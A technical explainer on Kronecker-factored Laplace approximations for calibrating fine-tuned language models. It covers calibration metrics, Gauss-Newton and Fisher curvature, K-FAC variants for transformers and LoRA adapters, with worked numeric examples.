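# Kronecker-Factored Laplace Approximations for Uncertainty in Large Language Models

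## How the Laplace approximation turns a trained model into a Bayesian one

The Laplace approximation adds uncertainty to an already fitted statistical model. For a neural network, it measures how steeply the training loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. It then places a Gaussian distribution over the weights, narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply and wide where the loss hardly changes. A network with a distribution over its weights, instead of one fixed setting, is a Bayesian neural network. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) traces the mathematics to the eighteenth century. MacKay (1992) first applied the approximation to neural networks in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, using it to put error bars on a network's weights and outputs.

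Researchers have recently begun applying the Laplace approximation to large language models. Most of this work concerns fine-tuned models, which developers have trained further on a modest amount of data for one task. Researchers want to measure these models' uncertainty because the models are often too confident in their answers.

### Overconfidence and how to measure it

A language model computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, which gives probabilities that add up to one. On a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D can serve as the model's confidence in each answer.

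Confidence of this kind is useful if it matches the rate of correct answers. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example, in which a calibrated model that makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.8 gets 80 right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of how far a model falls short of this. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, which fall into two bins. On 60 of them its average confidence is 0.90 and its accuracy is 0.75. On the other 40 its average confidence is 0.60 and its accuracy is 0.55. The gaps are 15 and 5 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 percentage points.

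Real values can be much worse. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Olmo2 families on factual questions, using the average probability of an answer's tokens as the model's confidence in it. The Llama model's ECE was 17 points on TriviaQA and 45 points on Natural Questions. All three models had been through post-training, the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that make a raw text predictor into an assistant. In all three families, the raw predictor was better calibrated on TriviaQA. Zhu and colleagues, in a 2023 analysis cited in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), traced the loss of calibration mainly to instruction tuning and synthetic training data. Ordinary fine-tuning can also harm calibration. In *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), confidence scores often rose from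 one pass through the training data to the next while the quality of the answers fell.

The training loss is part of the explanation. Classifiers usually train on the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average of minus the log probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Suppose a model answers three yes-or-no questions and gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01. It gets two right, and on the third it is 99% sure of the wrong answer. The three penalties are 0.105, 0.105 and 4.605, for an average of 1.61. A more cautious model with the same right and wrong answers, at 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3, averages 0.64. Answering every question with 0.5 would give 0.69, so the overconfident model has a higher loss than that even though it is right two times in three. On the training set, however, such confident mistakes have mostly disappeared by the end of training. Guo and colleagues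 observed that once an image classifier gets nearly every training example right, it can lower the loss further only by raising its confidence. In one of their runs, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test NLL got worse.

It helps to have both ECE and NLL because they measure different things. A model that answers every question in a balanced yes-or-no test with probability 0.5 has an ECE of zero but is useless, as its NLL of 0.69 shows.

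The simplest fix is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number T before the softmax. With T = 2, a logit of 3 in a two-way choice becomes 1.5, and the probability drops from 0.953 to 0.818. One fits T by minimising the NLL on held-out labelled examples. Temperature scaling preserves the order of the logits, so accuracy doesn't change. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, temperature scaling reduced the Llama model's ECE from 17 points to 2 on TriviaQA and from 45 to 5 on Natural Questions.

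A Bayesian method is worth using only if it improves on temperature scaling, which takes almost no computation. Temperature scaling has two weaknesses: it needs labelled data to spare, which a small fine-tuning set may not have, and it divides the logits by the same T for every question, whether the question resembles hundreds of training examples or none.

### Uncertainty about the weights and randomness in the data

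A single probability cannot express the difference between those two questions. Suppose someone has tossed one coin a million times and got heads half the time, while a second coin is bent and has never been tossed. The sensible probability of heads may be 0.5 for both. More tosses would barely change the estimate for the first coin, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the randomness of the toss itself, but they could change the estimate for the second a lot. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. In a fine-tuned language model, aleatoric uncertainty comes from questions whose labels are noisy or ambiguous. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too few examples to determine the weights, so that many settings fit the training data about equally well but disagree about a new question.

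That disagreement is measurable if one can draw several plausible settings of the weights and run each of them. Entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, supplies the scale. Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, use the usual decomposition:

epistemic uncertainty = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

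The left-hand side is the mutual information between the answer and the weights. Suppose two sampled models give "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The average prediction is 0.5, with an entropy of 0.693 (using natural logs), while each model alone has an entropy of 0.325. The mutual information is the difference, 0.368. If both models had given 0.5, the average would be the same, but the mutual information would be zero because each model's entropy would also be 0.693. A single checkpoint always has a mutual information of zero because its own prediction is the average.

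Qchohi and Rossi tracked this quantity in a six-layer transformer learning modular arithmetic from examples in its prompt. One of their two methods was a Laplace approximation over the last layer. When the number of training tasks became large enough for the model to generalise to new ones, epistemic uncertainty dropped sharply and aleatoric uncertainty stayed high, as they should. But when they replaced some of the labels in the prompt with random ones, both kinds of uncertainty rose, and epistemic uncertainty rose more under Laplace than under the other method. The two kinds are therefore harder to separate in a language model that learns its task from the prompt than their definitions suggest.

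### Prior, posterior and the fine-tuned checkpoint

To draw plausible weights one needs a distribution over them. Write θ for the weights and D for the training data. Before seeing the data, one assigns the weights a prior distribution, here a Gaussian centred on zero with variance 1/λ for every weight. The number λ is the prior precision. With λ = 100, for instance, the standard deviation is 0.1, and a weight of 0.5 would be a surprise that only strong evidence could justify. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the distribution over the weights after taking the data into account:

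p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) p(θ)

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns the product into a sum:

L(θ) = −log p(D | θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + constant

Both terms appear in ordinary training. The first is the NLL, summed over the examples instead of averaged, and the second is weight decay, the common penalty on large weights. (A training loop that averages the loss over N examples needs a weight decay of λ/N to match.) Minimising L therefore gives the most probable setting of the weights, called the maximum a posteriori or MAP estimate, which in practice is the checkpoint at the end of fine-tuning. A standard network can thus be seen as a degenerate case of a Bayesian one. *A Sober Look at LLMs for Material Discovery* (Kristiadi, Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues, 2024) describes the point estimate as a distribution with all its mass at one point, and hence with no uncertainty.

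For language models θ rarely stands for all the weights. Fine-tuning billions of them is expensive, and most practitioners use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each large weight matrix W₀ and trains a small correction beside it. A layer with input a then computes

h = W₀a + BAa

where A has only a few rows and B only a few columns. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, used rank 8 on a model whose attention matrices measure 4,096 by 4,096. Such a matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. Its correction holds 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 256 times fewer. Their method, Laplace-LoRA, puts the posterior over A and B alone and treats W₀ as known. The zero-centred prior also makes sense here in a way it would not for the full weights: when B is zero the correction vanishes and what remains is the pretrained model, so the prior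 favours staying close to it.

Yang and colleagues say they apply Bayesian methods to fine-tuning rather than pretraining because the large amount of pretraining data leaves less uncertainty about the weights, and large pretrained models are already fairly well calibrated. A fine-tuning set, by contrast, may have only a few thousand examples.

### The Gaussian around the checkpoint

The exact posterior is out of reach, because normalising it would mean integrating over every possible setting of the weights. Laplace's shortcut is to replace L by a quadratic. The second-order Taylor expansion around the MAP estimate is

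L(θ) ≈ L(θ_MAP) + gᵀ(θ − θ_MAP) + ½ (θ − θ_MAP)ᵀ (H + λI) (θ − θ_MAP)

Here g is the gradient of L at θ_MAP, H is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the summed training loss, and λI is the second derivative of the weight-decay term. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the middle term drops out. The posterior is proportional to exp(−L), and the exponential of minus a quadratic is a Gaussian:

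p(θ | D) ≈ N(θ_MAP, Σ), with Σ = (H + λI)⁻¹

The signs are easy to get wrong because some authors expand the log posterior and others expand its negative. Yang and colleagues expand the log posterior but print a minus sign before the quadratic term, and in their covariance λI has the wrong sign relative to the Hessian of the log-likelihood. Daxberger and colleagues make a similar mistake in one equation, where the prior's contribution to the curvature is negative. Readers can check the signs by confirming that more data and a stronger prior each make the posterior narrower.

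In a model with one weight and λ = 1, the posterior variance is 1/(H + 1). If the data make the loss curve sharply, with H = 99, the variance is 1/100 and the standard deviation is 0.1. Twice as much data of the same kind would roughly double H and so roughly halve the variance. If the loss is flat in that weight, H = 0 and the variance is 1, which is the prior variance, so it depends only on λ. Large networks have many nearly flat directions, which is why the choice of λ matters so much in practice.

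The method is attractive because all of this happens after training. It leaves the checkpoint unchanged and only requires computing the curvature and inverting it. Software packages that do this include Daxberger and colleagues' *laplace* for PyTorch and *laplax* (2025) for JAX.

The derivation relies on assumptions that fine-tuned language models meet only loosely. A Gaussian describes one valley of the loss and is symmetric around its lowest point, whatever the valley's true shape. The checkpoint may also not be at that lowest point. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned with weight decay set to zero and took checkpoints every 1,000 steps, so their checkpoints would minimise L with a positive λ only by accident. The gradient term is then not exactly zero, but the method drops it anyway. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*,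 acknowledge that training finds the MAP estimate only approximately. They tried a correction that continues the inference in a simplified model around the checkpoint. It could improve results on small problems but needed too much memory for larger ones. Whether the uncorrected method is good enough therefore has to be tested by experiment.

### From uncertain weights to uncertain answers

The Bayesian prediction for a new input x averages the model's output over the posterior:

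p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Where plausible weights give different predictions, averaging over them makes the classifier's output less extreme. MacKay called this effect "moderation" in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*.

The obvious way to estimate the integral is to draw weights from the Gaussian, run the network with each draw, and average the results. The method that usually works better treats the network as a linear function of its weights near the checkpoint:

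f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ_MAP) + J(x)(θ − θ_MAP)

The Jacobian J(x) holds the derivative of each logit with respect to each weight, so it has one row per logit and one column per weight. The approximation is linear in the weights only; as a function of the input x, the network is as nonlinear as before. And since a linear function of a Gaussian variable is itself Gaussian, the logits have a distribution that one can write down directly:

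f(x) ~ N( f(x, θ_MAP), J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ )

The mean logit vector is the one the original checkpoint produces. The Laplace approximation adds a covariance, which depends on the input and is large when the logits are sensitive to weights that the training data constrain only weakly.

A two-way choice with a single logit makes a convenient example. Imagine a toy model with two weights whose posterior variances are 2 and 1, with no correlation between them. For some input the logit is 3, and its derivatives with respect to the two weights are 2 and 1. The variance of the logit is then 2² × 2 + 1² × 1 = 9. The checkpoint alone would report a probability of 0.953. To average over the Gaussian, one can use the probit approximation, which replaces the logistic curve with a similar one that integrates exactly. For a logit with mean m and variance v, it amounts to dividing m by a factor that grows with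 v before computing the probability:

m / √(1 + πv/8)

With v = 9, the logit is multiplied by 1/√(1 + 9π/8), or about 0.47, so it falls from 3 to 1.41 and the probability becomes about 0.80. The predicted answer stays the same because the logit is still positive.

A second input with the same logit of 3 but derivatives half as large has a variance of 2.25, a shrinkage factor of 0.73 and a probability of about 0.90. In a two-way choice, the linearised Laplace approximation therefore acts like temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each input, 2.13 for the first and 1.37 for the second. A single fitted T cannot vary by input. This variation is an advantage only if the variances are right, because a poor estimate of Σ could give the high temperatures to the wrong inputs.

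With more than two answers, the logits also covary, and formulas that use each variance separately ignore this covariance. Yang and colleagues compared several methods on a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, and sampling worked best. They drew logit vectors from the full Gaussian, passed each through the softmax and averaged the probabilities. This takes much less compute than sampling weights, because the Gaussian has only four dimensions for four answer options and the network does not have to run again for each draw.

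Immer and colleagues attributed the linear approximation's better predictions, compared with those of the network itself, to how researchers compute the curvature. Nearly everyone replaces H with the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN), which leaves out the second derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. This is equivalent to assuming that the network is linear in its weights. The resulting Gaussian is therefore a posterior for the linear model, and using its samples in the original network mixes two different models.

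They illustrated the damage with a small example. The data are points on a line, labelled 0 to the left of a step and 1 to the right, and the model has a slope and an offset. Every plausible slope is positive, but the Gaussian is symmetric and also gives probability to negative slopes. A model sampled with a negative slope predicts the labels backwards. Given the same sample, the linearised model extends the trend it had near the checkpoint, and its predictions remain sensible.

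Immer and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a ten-class image dataset on which guessing would score 10%, and fitted one Kronecker-factored posterior to it. The checkpoint's accuracy was 80.9%. With the same posterior, the linearised predictive reached 81.4%, while sampling weights gave 21.7%. The linearised predictive was less well calibrated than the plain checkpoint, with an ECE of 8.4 points against 6.6. An older variant that samples weights from an artificially narrowed posterior kept an accuracy of 80.8%, so sampling can work if the samples stay close to the checkpoint. These results come from small image networks rather than language models, and the case for linearising rests as much on the argument about consistency as on the results. When the posterior covers only the final linear layer, the gap between sampling and linearising disappears because the logits are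 linear in those weights.

### The size of the matrix

The method described so far requires computing, storing and inverting H, which is a P by P matrix for a model with P weights. With seven billion weights, H has 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries and takes up about 200 million terabytes at four bytes per entry. LoRA makes H much smaller, but still not small enough. Yang and colleagues had about six million trainable weights, so H would have 3.6 × 10¹³ entries and fill 144 terabytes. The computation needed to invert H grows with the cube of P.

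One could keep only the diagonal, a single variance for each weight. That needs no more memory than the weights, but it discards every correlation between them, and Immer and colleagues found that it performs worse. Besides being too large, the exact Hessian can produce a negative variance. This happens when the model is not at a true minimum and the loss curves downwards in some direction by more than λ. A usable approximation has to rule out negative variances, fit in memory, and keep at least the correlations within each layer.

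## Gauss-Newton curvature and its Kronecker factors in a transformer

Two approximations make the Hessian H usable. The GGN rules out negative variances, and Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) then compresses each layer's block of the GGN into a pair of small matrices.

### Splitting the Hessian

The loss on a training example depends on the weights only through the logits. Differentiating twice with the chain rule and summing over the examples gives

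H = Σₙ JₙᵀSₙJₙ + Σₙ Σₘ rₙₘ ∇²fₘ(xₙ)

Jₙ is the Jacobian of the logits on example n. Sₙ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits, so it is only 4 by 4 for a question with four answer options. In the residual term, rₙₘ is the derivative of the loss with respect to logit m, and ∇²fₘ is the Hessian of that logit with respect to the weights. The GGN keeps the sum of the JᵀSJ products and drops the residual term.

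A model with one weight w shows what this changes. Suppose the logit for "yes" in a two-way choice is w², and "yes" is the correct answer. With p for the probability of "yes", the second derivative of the loss is

p(1 − p)(2w)² − 2(1 − p)

At w = 0.5, p is 0.56. The Gauss-Newton term is 0.25 and the residual term is −0.88, so the full second derivative is −0.63. Any prior precision below 0.63 would leave a negative variance. The GGN keeps only the first term, which can never be negative because its curvature in a direction v is (Jv)ᵀS(Jv) and S has no negative eigenvalues.

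Dropping the residual term also avoids computing the second derivatives of every logit with respect to every weight. Its effect on accuracy is less clear. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, proved an upper bound on the difference between the Hessian and the GGN. The bound shrinks with the derivatives rₙₘ and reaches zero when the model fits the data perfectly. For a classifier, the GGN also goes to zero there, so a small bound doesn't guarantee that the difference is small relative to the GGN. Both terms in the example contain the factor 1 − p, so both shrink as confidence grows. At w = 2, where p is 0.98, the GGN is 0.28 and the residual term is −0.04, but the GGN dominates mostly because the logit has become steeper.

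The Gauss-Newton approximation is better justified by its consistency with the linearised predictive described earlier. The residual term vanishes for a model that is linear in its weights, as Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026) note in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*.

### The softmax and the Fisher information

For the softmax with the usual NLL loss, the small matrix in the middle is

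S = diag(p) − ppᵀ

where p is now the vector of predicted probabilities. The diagonal entries are pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and the others are −pᵢpⱼ. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first row is 0.21, −0.07, −0.07, −0.07. Each row adds up to zero because adding the same number to every logit changes no probability. The correct label does not appear in S at all, and this is why the GGN equals another well-known matrix, the Fisher information.

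To compute the Fisher information, one takes each training input, draws a label from the model's own predicted distribution, and computes the gradient of the log-likelihood for that label. The Fisher is the expected outer product of this gradient with itself, summed over the inputs:

F = Σₙ E[∇log p(y | xₙ, θ) ∇log p(y | xₙ, θ)ᵀ], with y drawn from p(y | xₙ, θ)

The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is p − e, where e is 1 at the drawn label and 0 elsewhere. The average of e over the model's own distribution is p, so the average of (p − e)(p − e)ᵀ is the covariance matrix of e, which is diag(p) − ppᵀ. Multiplying this matrix by Jᵀ on the left and J on the right converts it from logits to weights and gives the GGN. For example, if the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 in a two-way choice, the gradient with respect to the single logit is −0.2 when the draw is "yes" and 0.8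 when it is "no". Its average square is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, which equals p(1 − p).

The equivalence means that ordinary backpropagation is enough to estimate the GGN. An exact calculation needs one backward pass per logit for each example, so a four-way question takes four passes and a prediction over a 32,000-token vocabulary takes 32,000. Sampling labels instead takes only one pass per draw, and one draw per example is the usual choice, according to *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025).

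Many programs use the training label instead of sampling one from the model's distribution. This gives the "empirical Fisher", which takes less computation because it reuses the gradients from training. Kunstner and colleagues emphasise that, despite its name, it is not a sampling estimate of the Fisher, because the training labels do not come from the model's distribution. The two matrices are close only if the model's probabilities are close to the true ones.

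The Fisher and the empirical Fisher can differ greatly on an overfitted checkpoint. Suppose the model assigns the correct training label a probability of 0.99. The Fisher contribution at that label's logit is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The empirical Fisher contribution is the squared gradient for the training label, 0.01² = 0.0001, which is 99 times smaller. A Laplace approximation built on the empirical Fisher would therefore have a much wider posterior. If the training label is wrong and the model assigns it a probability of 0.01, the empirical Fisher contribution is 0.98, while the Fisher contribution is still 0.0099.

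Kunstner and colleagues suggest that the empirical Fisher may work in optimisation for a reason unrelated to curvature, by adapting the steps to noise in the gradients. This would not justify using it in a Laplace approximation, which needs the matrix to measure curvature. They also report that others have reimplemented K-FAC with the empirical Fisher, and that some papers call it simply "the Fisher". Some statisticians, meanwhile, use "empirical Fisher" for the matrix F above. Anyone comparing two K-FAC Laplace results should therefore check where the labels came from.

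### K-FAC for one linear layer

The GGN is still a P by P matrix. In *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, Martens and Grosse (2015) found a compact approximation by looking at how a gradient arises in a single layer.

A layer with weight matrix W maps an input a to the output s = Wa. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to s, the gradient with respect to W is the outer product gaᵀ, so each weight's gradient is the activation at its input multiplied by the gradient at its output. For example, if a = (1, 2) and g = (3, −1), the gradients are 3 and 6 in the first row of W and −1 and −2 in the second. The two vectors determine all four gradients, so the four cannot take arbitrary values.

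Stacking the columns of gaᵀ gives one long vector, a ⊗ g. The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of the left-hand object by the whole of the right-hand one. The outer product of this vector with itself is

(a ⊗ g)(a ⊗ g)ᵀ = aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ

For N training examples, the layer's block of the GGN is therefore N times an average of Kronecker products. K-FAC replaces the average of the products with the product of the averages:

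N · E[aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ] ≈ N · U ⊗ V, with U = E[aaᵀ] and V = E[ggᵀ]

The expectations are over the training inputs and over labels drawn from the model. Most papers call the two factors A and B, but here those letters already stand for the LoRA matrices.

For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, the full block is 16.8 million by 16.8 million. Its entries, about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ of them, would fill more than 1,100 terabytes at four bytes each. U and V are each 4,096 by 4,096, so together they have 33.6 million entries and take up 134 megabytes, twice as much as the weights. Inversion also takes much less computation, because the inverse of U ⊗ V is U⁻¹ ⊗ V⁻¹. In an adapter matrix, one dimension equals the rank, so one factor is tiny, and Laplace-LoRA stores the large one in low-rank form.

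The factor N is easy to omit by mistake because deep learning software often averages the loss over a batch, while the posterior precision uses the sum over the whole training set. With 5,000 examples, omitting N makes the data's contribution to the precision 5,000 times too small. Dangel and colleagues keep this scaling factor separate from the rest of the loss throughout their tutorial to reduce the chance of such bugs.

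### The error from averaging separately

Martens and Grosse call the replacement "a major approximation" and did not expect it to become exact under any realistic assumptions. We can see why in a layer with a single weight, where the factors are two numbers, the average squared input and the average squared gradient.

Suppose one training example has a squared input of 1 and a squared gradient of 9, and another has 9 and 1. The true average product is (9 + 9)/2 = 9. K-FAC averages each quantity separately and multiplies the averages, which gives 5 × 5 = 25. If the pairs are instead (1, 1) and (9, 9), the true average product is (1 + 81)/2 = 41, but the separate averages are still 5 and 5, so K-FAC gives 25 again.

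| Squared input and gradient | True total curvature | K-FAC total curvature | True variance (λ = 1) | K-FAC variance (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 9) and (9, 1) | 18 | 50 | 0.053 | 0.020 |
| (1, 1) and (9, 9) | 82 | 50 | 0.012 | 0.020 |

K-FAC overstates the curvature when large inputs go with small gradients, so the posterior is too narrow and the model stays overconfident. If large inputs go with large gradients instead, K-FAC understates the curvature and the posterior is too wide. The error is the covariance between the squared input and the squared gradient, which is −16 in the first row and +16 in the second, and its sign can't be determined from the stored factors.

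Dangel and colleagues list two cases in which K-FAC is exact, and use both to test software: a data set with only one example, and regression with squared error in a network whose layers are all linear. In the linear case, the gradient factor is the same for every example, so it cannot correlate with the inputs. For a realistic network, Martens and Grosse compared the exact Fisher with the K-FAC approximation on the middle four layers of a small digit classifier with 20 units per hidden layer. They concluded that K-FAC captured the "coarse structure", which is modest support for using it on a language model.

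### Adding the prior

The posterior precision for a layer is N · U ⊗ V + λI. One cannot invert this by inverting U and V separately, because adding λI destroys the Kronecker structure. The exact solution uses the eigendecompositions of the two factors. If U has eigenvalues uᵢ and V has eigenvalues vⱼ, then U ⊗ V has the eigenvalues uᵢvⱼ, one for every pair, and its eigenvectors are Kronecker products of those of U and V. Adding λI changes the eigenvalues but leaves the eigenvectors alone, so the posterior variance along each eigenvector is

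1 / (N uᵢvⱼ + λ)

The same decomposition gives this layer's contribution to the variance of a logit. We rotate the gradient of the logit with respect to W into the two sets of eigenvectors with two matrix multiplications, square each entry, multiply it by the corresponding variance and sum the results. This does not require storing the full covariance matrix in memory.

A common shortcut adds √λ to each factor instead. Leaving N aside, this gives

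(U + √λI) ⊗ (V + √λI) = U ⊗ V + λI + √λ(U ⊗ I + I ⊗ V)

The last term should not be there. It is never negative, so the shortcut always makes the posterior too narrow, and the relative error is largest in directions where the data contribute little curvature. With λ = 1, take a direction with u = 4 and v = 0. The data contribute no curvature, so the variance should equal the prior variance of 1. The shortcut gives a precision of (4 + 1)(0 + 1) = 5 and a variance of 0.2. Where u and v are both 4, the precision is 25 instead of 17, a much smaller relative error.

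An optimiser can tolerate this extra term because it uses λ as damping, to keep steps from becoming too large. The exact value of λ matters only for how well training goes. In a Laplace approximation, λ is the precision of the prior, so the extra term makes the prior stronger than intended.

### Correcting the eigenvalues

The eigenvectors also make a better approximation possible. Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC), which George and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but replaces each eigenvalue uᵢvⱼ with the average squared coordinate of the gradients along the corresponding eigenvector. The example with one weight has only one coordinate, so EK-FAC recovers the true averages of 9 and 41. Adding λI works as before.

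The correction requires another pass over the data after the eigenvectors are computed. It also stores a separate eigenvalue for each weight, or 16.8 million for the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, whereas K-FAC can rebuild all of its eigenvalues from two lists of 4,096. The corrected block is still approximate. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, note that the eigenvectors still come from the separate averages, and that EK-FAC ignores any correlation between coordinates that remains after the rotation.

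### Correlations between layers

K-FAC and EK-FAC, as Laplace methods use them, treat each layer as independent of the others. The smallest network with two layers computes the logit w₂w₁x. If both weights are 1, the data can determine the product w₂w₁ but not how it divides between the weights, since raising one and lowering the other by the same small amount leaves the product almost unchanged. If the data contribute a curvature of 99 for each weight, the GGN is a 2 by 2 matrix with 99 in every position. With λ = 1, the posterior variance of w₁ is about 0.50, because only the prior constrains the difference between the two weights.

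Deleting the off-diagonal entries reduces that variance to 0.01. The logit, however, depends equally on both weights, and its variance at x = 1 rises from 0.010 to 0.020. In this network, the logit's variance is always too large by a factor of two. In a larger network, the logits for some input might depend on a combination of weights that the training data did not constrain, and the layer-by-layer posterior could then be far too narrow. For a logit that depended on w₁ − w₂, the variance would be 2 with the full matrix and 0.02 without the off-diagonal entries. A LoRA adapter multiplies its two matrices together, as this network does with w₁ and w₂.

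Martens and Grosse give some reason to think that dropping the links between layers is tolerable. They found that the blocks linking non-neighbouring layers are close to zero in the inverse of the Fisher, though not in the Fisher itself. The covariance in a Laplace approximation is such an inverse. They also derived a version of K-FAC that keeps the links between neighbouring layers.

### Weights shared across token positions

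The derivation so far assumed that a layer processes one input vector per example. In a transformer, the same W multiplies the activations at every token position, so the gradient for an example is a sum of outer products, g₁a₁ᵀ + g₂a₂ᵀ + …, instead of a single one. Multiplying this sum by itself produces a term for every pair of positions, or 10,000 terms for a 100-token question.

*Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Eschenhagen, Immer and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to simplify this. K-FAC-expand drops the terms that pair different positions and treats each position as a separate example. K-FAC-reduce first averages the activations over the positions and sums the gradients, so that each example again has one input vector and one gradient vector.

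Expand and reduce can each be inaccurate where the other does better. Suppose a single weight is applied to a sequence of two tokens. If the activations are 1 and 1 and the gradients are 1 and −1, the total gradient is 1 − 1 = 0 and the true curvature is zero. Reduce correctly gives zero, while expand multiplies an average squared activation of 1 by a summed squared gradient of 2 and gives 2. If the activations are instead 1 and −1 with the same gradients, the total gradient is 2 and the true curvature is 4. Expand still gives 2, but reduce gives zero because the activations cancel, so the posterior for that weight would be the same as the prior.

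According to Eschenhagen and colleagues, expand suits a loss with one term per token, as in ordinary language-model training, and reduce suits a loss with one term per sequence. By this rule, a model fine-tuned to choose among A, B, C and D should use reduce, because each question contributes one term. They proved that each variant is exact in its own setting for networks with only linear layers and squared error. The proof for expand fails even for very simple transformers, because attention mixes information across positions.

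On nanoGPT, a small implementation of the GPT-2 language model, reduce computed the factors in 70% of the time that expand took. Eschenhagen and colleagues also tried both variants in a Laplace approximation that set the weight decay of an image classifier while it trained on CIFAR-10. Reduce halved the running time but gave a worse test NLL, 0.70 against 0.42 for expand, or 0.35 against 0.24 when they also trained on altered copies of the images. An image classifier has one loss term per image, so in theory reduce was the better choice. The experiment tested a whole training procedure rather than the quality of a posterior around a fixed checkpoint, but it suggests that the form of the loss is a poor guide to which variant will give better probabilities. Earlier work on transformers had used expand, mostly without discussing the choice.

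### Why a confident checkpoint has almost no curvature

More accurate Kronecker factors cannot help if there is little curvature to approximate. For a two-way choice, S is the single number p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99. With more answers, the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ goes to zero as one probability approaches 1. A checkpoint trained until it assigns probability close to 1 to every training label therefore has a GGN close to zero.

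The table shows the effect on a weight that shifts the logit one for one on each of 1,000 training examples, with λ = 1:

| Probability on every training example | p(1 − p) | Total curvature | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 250 | 0.004 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 90 | 0.011 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 9.9 | 0.092 |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.91 |

The prior variance is 1, so the 1,000 examples in the last row have barely reduced the uncertainty. Larger logits often come with larger derivatives, which offset some of the drop in curvature, but p(1 − p) falls exponentially as the logit grows. In the earlier example with the logit w², moving from w = 2 to w = 3 raises the squared derivative from 16 to 36 but still lowers the GGN from 0.28 to 0.004.

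A wide posterior reduces overconfidence by making the predictions less extreme. But in the limit the covariance of the logits becomes JJᵀ/λ, which contains no information about which directions in weight space the training data constrained. An input no longer gets a smaller variance for resembling hundreds of training examples, and the overall amount of correction depends on λ.

The width is also partly an artefact of the quadratic approximation. In the last row of the table, the logit on every example is about 9.2. Lowering the weight by 9.2 would bring all the logits to zero and every predicted probability to 0.5. The summed loss would rise by about 693, which effectively rules that weight out. Under the GGN quadratic, the rise is only about 4. The loss is nearly flat at the checkpoint but steep further away, and a Gaussian fitted to the curvature at one point cannot represent that change.

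### From optimisers to billion-parameter models

Kronecker factors came into Bayesian deep learning from optimisation. Martens and Grosse developed K-FAC in 2015 to speed up training and estimated the gradient factor by drawing labels from the model. Botev and colleagues (2017) worked from the GGN and, according to Porrello and colleagues, computed that factor exactly, with one backward pass per logit. Ritter and colleagues (2018) used Kronecker factors in a Laplace approximation for neural networks. By 2021, Daxberger and colleagues' software package offered them as an option, before anyone had combined them with LoRA.

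The largest computations of this kind come from work on influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if a training example were removed. The estimate multiplies the example's gradient by the inverse of GGN + λI and then by the gradient of the output being studied, so it needs the same inverse as a Laplace approximation. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on four pretrained language models with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Heo and colleagues used it on fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the gradient of a single training example takes up 62 gigabytes in half precision. Computing the factors for a small adapter on a seven-billion-parameter model is much easier.

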